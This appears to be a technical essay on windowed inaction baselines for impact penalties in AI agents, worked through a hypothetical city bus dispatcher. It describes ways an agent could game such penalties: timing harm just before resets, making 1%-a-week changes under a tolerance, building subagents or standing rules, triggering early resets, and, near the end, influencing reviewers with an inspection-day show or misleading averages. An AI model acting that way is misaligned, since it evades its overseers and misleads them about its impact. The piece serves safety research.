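A blocked storm drain shows up just as clearly in a comparison that began last Monday as in one that began at launch. A designer can therefore shorten the comparison itself. With a windowed baseline, the designer discards the old do-nothing world every $\tau$ steps, copies the actual world, and starts a new do-nothing history from the copy:

$$s'_t = s_t^{(k)}, \qquad k = \tau\left\lfloor \frac{t-1}{\tau} \right\rfloor.$$

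The brackets mean rounding down, so $k$ is the step of the latest reset. With $\tau = 1$ this is the stepwise inaction baseline, and if $\tau$ is longer than the agent will ever run, it is the original inaction baseline. The bus dispatcher decides once a minute, so a weekly window has $\tau = 10{,}080$.

Designs from 2025 and 2026 still use short intervals. Nayebi and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* both compare each action with a no-op taken at the same moment. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. They say this avoids penalizing the agent repeatedly for a single action, or at all for doing nothing.

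### Drift inside a window

With the illustrative figures, the gap from holding one bus starts at $10^{-10}$ of its saturated size. It grows about 11-fold in 7 days and about 33,000-fold in 30 days, and it is near saturation by day 66. A weekly or monthly reset therefore happens long before this gap matters.

Copying errors are a bigger problem. The designer has to start the new timetable city from sensor data and records, and any error grows at the same rate as the agent's own disturbance. The table compares a held bus with a 0.1% copying error, both as shares of the saturated gap.

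| Days since reset | Gap from one held bus | Gap from the copying error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | a billionth | 1.1% |
| 20 | a ten-millionth | saturated |
| 30 | three millionths | saturated |
| 66 | 86% | saturated |

A month between resets is too long for anything chaotic that the designer can't observe very precisely. Even a week is doubtful for the weather because errors in the clouds grow quickly at first, so the designer would still have to copy in the observed weather every day. Random differences build up more slowly. If the designer simulates the operator's cash balance with fresh random numbers, the random part of the gap has a standard deviation of about €2,840 after a week and €20,500 after a year.

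Short windows also make the penalty weight easier to choose. In the ambulance example, the saturated gap kept $\beta$ below 2.5. With weekly resets, drift no longer sets that limit, but the intended effects of the dispatcher's work still limit $\beta$ because they also make the city differ from the baseline.

The penalty under a windowed baseline depends on more information, though. The stepwise penalty depends only on the previous state and the latest action, while the windowed penalty also depends on the city's state at the last reset and how long ago that was. Most learning methods assume that the agent's input contains everything the reward depends on, so the designer has to add both to the input. For the original inaction baseline, Krakovna has suggested instead simulating the agent's policy and the no-op for a random number of steps and penalizing the agent once for the difference.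 A designer could do the same once per window, but would then need a model of every action's effects, not just the no-op's.

### Harm that matures after the reset

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. The vase is already falling when the last step before impact begins, so it would break even if the agent did nothing in that step. A comparison with the stepwise baseline therefore shows no loss. A baseline reset weekly misses the loss only if the reset falls in the few seconds while the vase is in the air.

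The baseline comparison misses slower harms more often. If a harm takes $L$ steps to appear and the agent acts at a random moment, the baseline resets before the harm appears with probability $L/\tau$, or with certainty once $L$ exceeds $\tau$. With weekly resets, the comparison misses a harm that takes two days to appear 29% of the time. If the dispatcher skips maintenance and the buses start to fail 180 days later, it always misses the breakdowns.

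Inaction rollouts, which compare simulated futures from the actual and the baseline world, can recover such harms. The rollouts have to cover 180 days to show the breakdowns, but the gap caused by holding one bus stops growing after 66 days, so the drift that the resets removed from the present comes back in the simulated futures. A 30-day rollout would contain little of this drift but would miss the breakdowns.

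Krakovna has proposed running rollouts only when the baseline is about to restart, rather than at every step. With weekly windows, that means 52 pairs a year instead of more than half a million. At each reset, the designer would simulate both futures and penalize the agent for the harm already on its way before discarding the old baseline. This makes long rollouts practical, but they remain just as chaotic.

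### Actions that need a follow-up

In an inaction rollout, the agent stops acting right after its latest action. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent can then jump but can't plan its landing, so it is penalized for the first half of a harmless action as if it would never carry out the second half.

The discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, includes a related difficulty called the "winding road" problem. An agent driving a car has to turn the wheel at every bend. If it doesn't turn, the simulated car leaves the road at this bend, and if it turns but then stops steering, the car leaves the road at the next one. The two futures differ, so the agent is penalized at each bend for staying on the road. If the baseline had begun with the car in its garage, these turns would have added no extra penalty.

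*(In)action rollouts* notes that the rollout could follow some other policy, and Lindner and colleagues suggest the agent's own current policy. The simulated agent would then land after it jumped. But suppose the dispatcher intends to close the line to the quiet district this week. If it skips the instruction on Monday, its policy sends the instruction on Tuesday. The line ends up closed either way, so the penalty for closing it is almost zero.

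Naiff and Goel consider having the agent choose a whole policy for the next $\tau$ steps and comparing it with $\tau$ steps of doing nothing. This amounts to a windowed baseline applied in advance. The jump and the landing belong to the same plan. So does the closure of the line, which now shows up in the comparison because the baseline contains a week without the closure. The comparison still misses harm that appears after the plan ends.

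All this assumes that doing nothing is a sensible comparison, which it isn't in a moving car. A baseline set at the start doesn't always avoid this problem, since Lindner and colleagues note that the agent may take over a car that a person is already driving. A windowed baseline recreates the problem at every reset. When the baseline resets at midnight on Sunday, the simulated car has nobody steering it, and the agent is compared with the resulting crash for the rest of the week.

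The dispatcher's no-op gets worse as the city comes to depend on the agent. It was safe at launch, when the buses were still running to the timetable. After three years of the agent sending them elsewhere, a simulation that returns the city to the old timetable on a Monday morning may begin with buses on the wrong side of town.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy instead, but add that this takes time and isn't always feasible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, for agents that can hand any decision to a human. Kosoy's baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. It is a standard for performance rather than impact, but a designer could borrow the policy behind it and compare the AI dispatcher with a human dispatcher who takes over at each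 reset. The designer would then need a model of that human, and the agent would be penalized for differences in working style.

A harmless no-op can also leave a bad situation in place. Tong and colleagues built a grid world in which a person is trapped in a large water vat and the agent, which only has to reach a goal square, can free the person by smashing the vat. In one layout, the vat stood in the agent's way. Agents without any penalty smashed it to save time, which freed the person in 98.7% of the last 100 training episodes. A stepwise penalty on side effects cut the rescue rate to 0.3%. The penalty was working as designed, because the person stays trapped by default and a broken vat counts as damage. Adding a reward for improving the person's situation raised the rate to 99.8%.

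### One per cent a week

An agent might be able to cause a large change through steps too small to detect within any one window, depending on how the designer penalizes those steps.

Take a world in which nothing changes unless the agent acts, and let $z_i$ be the state at the end of window $i$. Doing nothing for a window leaves the world as it was, so at the reset the agent pays for $d(z_i; z_{i-1})$. If the deviation measure obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then

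$$d(z_n; z_0) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(z_i; z_{i-1}).$$

The total penalty for many small steps is therefore at least as large as the penalty for one large step. Unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility all obey the inequality, so none of them penalizes gradual change less than sudden change in such a world.

A tolerance removes this protection. Naiff and Goel describe an impact tolerance $\varepsilon$ that separates low impact from high. If a designer applies one to each window and does not penalize impact below it, the agent can cause the maximum tolerated impact every week. At 1% a week, the average wait for a bus rises by 68% in a year, from 8 minutes to 13.4, without the agent ever exceeding the tolerance. With the original inaction baseline, the agent would exceed the same tolerance in the second week.

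Squaring the deviation is less drastic but works in the same direction. A change of size $x$ made in $n$ equal steps costs

$$n\left(\frac{x}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{x^2}{n},$$

so spreading it over 52 weeks reduces the penalty to a fifty-second of what a single step would cost. Coarse-graining can have a similar effect if the designer sorts values into bins. A change that stays within its bin costs nothing, and if the new bins are centred on the latest value, the next change starts from zero again.

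Rescaling can also reduce the penalty for later steps. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a natural scale for attainable utility, which is the total the agent could attain after taking the baseline action. A designer who divides the penalty by this total has to recompute the total in every state. If it grows by 1% a week, the penalty for the same absolute change is about 40% smaller after a year.

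In a world that changes by itself, even a plain additive charge can fall short. Write $F^m(z)$ for the state that $z$ leads to after $m$ windows of doing nothing. The triangle inequality now gives

$$d\big(z_n; F^n(z_0)\big) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(F^{n-i}(z_i);\, F^{n-i+1}(z_{i-1})\big).$$

Each term on the right is the gap that the agent opened in one window, as it stands at the end of window $n$. But the designer penalized the agent for the gap's original size, so the total penalty is more than enough if gaps fade and may be far too small if they grow. Suppose worse service makes some passengers buy cars, whose traffic slows the buses and drives more passengers away, so that the effect grows by 5% a week without further action by the agent. A 1% change in the first week then becomes 12% by the end of the year, but the agent was penalized for only 1%.

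The designer can run a second baseline alongside the weekly one, restarting it once a year and using it only for variables that drift little, such as the number of departures on each line. Gradual cuts to the service would then stay visible for up to a year. The yearly baseline doesn't help with the passengers who bought cars, because a year-long simulation gets that kind of behaviour wrong.

### Timing around the reset

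Resetting the baseline to the current state removes the agent's reason to undo its earlier work. The agent that rescued a vase from a conveyor belt has no reason to put it back once the rescue is part of the baseline. The 5:40 bus that the dispatcher added for the hospital becomes part of the baseline within a week, so withdrawing it three years later would count as a new deviation.

But damage also becomes part of the baseline. If the dispatcher has taken buses away from the quiet district, the baseline after the reset is a district without buses. Attainable utility, which usually counts gains as well as losses, would then penalize the agent for restoring the service. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not penalize the restoration, but the agent would have no reason to carry it out.

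Undoing an effect is worthwhile if the repair loses less reward than the penalties that would otherwise build up before the next reset. With a standing penalty of 0.1 a minute and a repair that loses 300 in reward, at least 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, have to remain. If the baseline restarts at midnight on Sunday, the dispatcher will repair such damage until ten o'clock on Friday evening. After that it will leave the damage alone and let the reset remove the penalty.

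The agent can also use the reset schedule to choose when to do harm. In the ambulance example, parking spare buses on the route added 0.1 a minute to the reward and widened the gap by 0.05. Spare buses have no timetable, so under the no-op they stay where they are, and after a reset the parking incurs no penalty. With $\beta = 5$, a dispatcher that parks them in the last minute before midnight incurs a penalty of 0.25 once, and the reward makes up for it within three minutes. To deter this over a one-year horizon, $\beta$ would have to exceed a million.

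The designer can make the day of the week irrelevant by penalizing the gap once, at the reset, and multiplying the penalty by the length of the window. A lasting change then gets the same penalty whether the agent makes it on Monday or on Sunday. In the parking example, $\beta$ would have to be above 104, which is 52 times the old lower limit of 2, because the agent is now penalized for one week and rewarded for 52. The single penalty also misses anything the agent does and undoes between resets, so the agent could block the ambulance route every Tuesday and clear it every Saturday without being penalized.

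Windows would also fix the penalty that Griffin, Skalse and colleagues put on changes in the gap, which cancels out for an agent that never stops. Because each window ends, the changes within it add up to the gap at its end. The designer has to leave out the drop to zero at the reset, or that drop will cancel the window's penalty.

A sliding window has no edge at all. At every step, the designer compares the actual world with the world in which the agent did nothing for the last $\tau$ steps. This means simulating a full week for every minute of operation. Offsetting also becomes less attractive, for a slightly odd reason. Suppose the agent makes a change and undoes it $u$ steps later, with $u$ less than $\tau$. It pays for $u$ steps while the change stands. Once the start of the window has moved past the change, the baseline contains the change without the undoing, and the agent pays for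 another $u$ steps. Leaving the change alone costs $\tau$ steps of penalty, so undoing it pays only if

$$2u < \tau,$$

even if the undoing itself is free. With a weekly window, the agent has a reason to undo a change for three and a half days.

Random resets take less computation. If each step has a probability of $1/\tau$ of being a reset, the expected time to the next one is always the same, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for Sunday. However, some windows last much longer than average. With an average of 30 days, the last reset was more than 66 days ago about 11% of the time, and the gap is then saturated. With an average of a week, this happens only 0.008% of the time. Drawing the length of each window evenly from a range such as 5 to 9 days would rule out the long ones, but the agent would know on day 8 that a reset is near.

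### The trade-off behind the choice of window

Krakovna has illustrated the trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding a reason to offset them with a self-driving car. The car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and it then keeps its speed under the no-op. A pedestrian is crossing ahead, where the car has a red light. As with the open door, the stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent once, when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and braking would count as a deviation, so the agent has a reason not to brake.

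If the inaction baseline starts before the journey, the pedestrian is alive in it, so the agent brakes. Braking returns the world to its do-nothing course, which is also why the agent at the conveyor belt put the rescued vase back. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two cases has to come from the task reward, because the baseline can't capture it.

Resetting the baseline at intervals separates the car and the vase by how long each change has lasted. If the reset comes after the journey is over, the agent brakes, and if the rescued vase survives until the reset, it is safe from then on. Naiff and Goel argue for this compromise because brief disturbances should usually end, while people build on changes that have lasted. They also acknowledge that the agent will offset its effects within the window and miss delayed effects beyond it. The vase is a fair test of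 their view that short-term offsetting may not be too bad, because the agent can put it back on the belt within a minute of rescuing it, and a window long enough for the car to complete its journey will not prevent that.

The dispatcher's window should be longer than its own follow-ups take, which may be hours, and shorter than nurses need to find a flat near the new bus route, which may be a few months. Copying errors in chaotic variables suggest an upper limit of about two weeks. A week is therefore reasonable for running the buses day to day, but it is too short for maintenance, where the harm takes half a year to appear, so no single value of $\tau$ works well for an agent in charge of both.

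### Ways to make the no-op cheaper

The penalty depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the agent can influence that. Armstrong has shown this in a grid world. A robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button, and the penalty measures how its ability to reach a red button changes with each step. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps but passes close to the red one, while a detour that stays further away takes 46.

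The robot can also block its own movement towards the red button for a number of turns. It is penalised once for the block and can then take the direct route without further penalty, because it couldn't have reached the red button quickly from any square along the way. If the block lasts long enough for the total penalty to be low, this beats taking either route without a block. The block doesn't prevent any harm, since the robot never wanted to press the red button.

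Armstrong calls the stepwise baseline time-inconsistent because the agent would give up reward now to restrict what it can do later. In the same example, the starting-state and inaction baselines give the agent a similar reason to restrict itself. One reply was that the inconsistency appears only because the model of the world leaves out the restriction. If the state records whether the restriction is in force, the agent's preferences are consistent, but the penalty then depends on the restriction, which isn't what the designer wanted either. Another reply was that such restrictions are sometimes desirable, because an agent may give up general power and keep only what its task needs.

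In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong describes a more serious way for the agent to escape the penalty. The agent builds a subagent that pursues the same reward, and from then on takes only the no-op. Its latest action is then identical to the no-op baseline, so the stepwise penalty is zero whatever the subagent does and whichever deviation measure the designer uses. If the world is partly random, some penalty may remain, but it partly measures that randomness.

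A subagent can be as simple as a standing rule, written into the control software by the dispatcher, that makes every late bus skip the quiet district. From then on, if the dispatcher sends no instruction, the rule stays in force. With a windowed baseline, the dispatcher is penalized for the rule's effects only until the next reset, because after that the timetable city has the same rule. A longer window only delays the end of the penalty. The measure keeps counting the rule's effects only if the baseline dates from before the rule. Armstrong finds that a subagent makes no difference under the original inaction baseline, provided that the measure concerns the state of the world rather than the agent's own abilities.

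A subagent can act as a loophole even when the measure concerns the agent's own abilities. Armstrong writes in *Subagents and impact measures* that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. Naiff and Goel add that the agent could get the same result by convincing a human to do its bidding. For example, a dispatcher could persuade the operator to adopt its plan as the new official timetable, and would then have no further instructions to send.

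One commenter replied to Armstrong that inaction rollouts solve part of the problem. They compare the agent's action followed by $k$ no-ops with $k+1$ no-ops, for every $k$, so an agent that builds a subagent is penalized for whatever the subagent then does in the simulation. The designer could also add an auxiliary reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed, to ensure that the penalty isn't zero. Armstrong answered that a penalty above zero isn't enough. The designer has set the penalty's weight so that the agent does something rather than nothing, and building a subagent may incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the job, since the agent is penalized for it only once and a subagent can control its effects very finely.

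The winding road gives the agent even more reason to build a subagent. An agent that steers for itself incurs a penalty at every bend, while one that builds a driver incurs a single penalty and then does nothing. The rollout begins when the driver is built, so it works like an inaction baseline from that moment, and the driver's later turns add no penalty. Because the simulated future includes the driver's behaviour but not the agent's own further actions, a limit on what the agent could do becomes a limit on what the subagent actually does. In Armstrong's example, the agent may not gain the ability to teleport if this brings a red button within reach, but the subagent may gain it as long as it never presses the button.

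### What sets off a reset

A clock is the simplest trigger for resetting the baseline and the hardest for the agent to influence, though the agent can plan around the scheduled resets. Other triggers would tie the reset to an event.

Krakovna has suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward, if rewards are rare. This handles both awkward examples. The agent that rescues the vase gets its reward at once, so the baseline restarts with the vase safe. The agent that opens its front door on the way to the shop gets no reward until it arrives, so the door is still closed in the baseline, and the agent closes the real door to match. The rule fails for the dispatcher, because the agent is rewarded nearly every minute for shortening some passenger's wait. The baseline would restart each time, making it stepwise again.

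An agent with distinct tasks could misuse the rule by finishing a trivial task to reset the baseline. If a lasting side effect carries a penalty of $p$ a minute and the agent can finish such a task in ten minutes, the total penalty is at most $10p$. In general, an early reset spares the agent the penalty per minute times the number of minutes left in the window. With a 30-day window and a penalty of 0.1 a minute, the agent would give up as much as 4,320 in reward to bring about an early reset. It might split its work into many small tasks, or keep an easy one in reserve.

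Requiring human approval for each reset looks safer. The operator would review the changes since the last reset and restart the baseline only if they were acceptable. The 5:40 bus would become permanent because somebody had judged it useful, and the agent would keep incurring a penalty for the blocked ambulance route until it cleared the road. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, so that the operator doesn't have to watch all the time. Drift would trigger reviews as well. With a threshold of 1% of the saturated gap, one held bus would trigger a review after about 53 days, and a copying error of 0.1% would trigger one within a week.

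The operator also can't put off the decision for long. While the blocked ambulance route awaits repair, the whole baseline gets older, and after a few weeks the penalty for the blocked route can't be distinguished from the penalties for chaotic differences between the baseline and the actual city. Approving only part of the city's current state as the new baseline is difficult, because a simulation that starts with today's 5:40 bus and last month's ambulance route starts from a state that never existed.

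A reviewer may also approve a large change if it comes in small steps. An operator who would refuse to cut the quiet district's service by 41% might approve a 1% cut in each of 52 weekly reviews, which compounds to the same total. Because approval ends a standing penalty, the agent also has a reason to influence the reviewer. It could run an excellent service on inspection day, or report average waiting times for the whole city when the damage is in one district.
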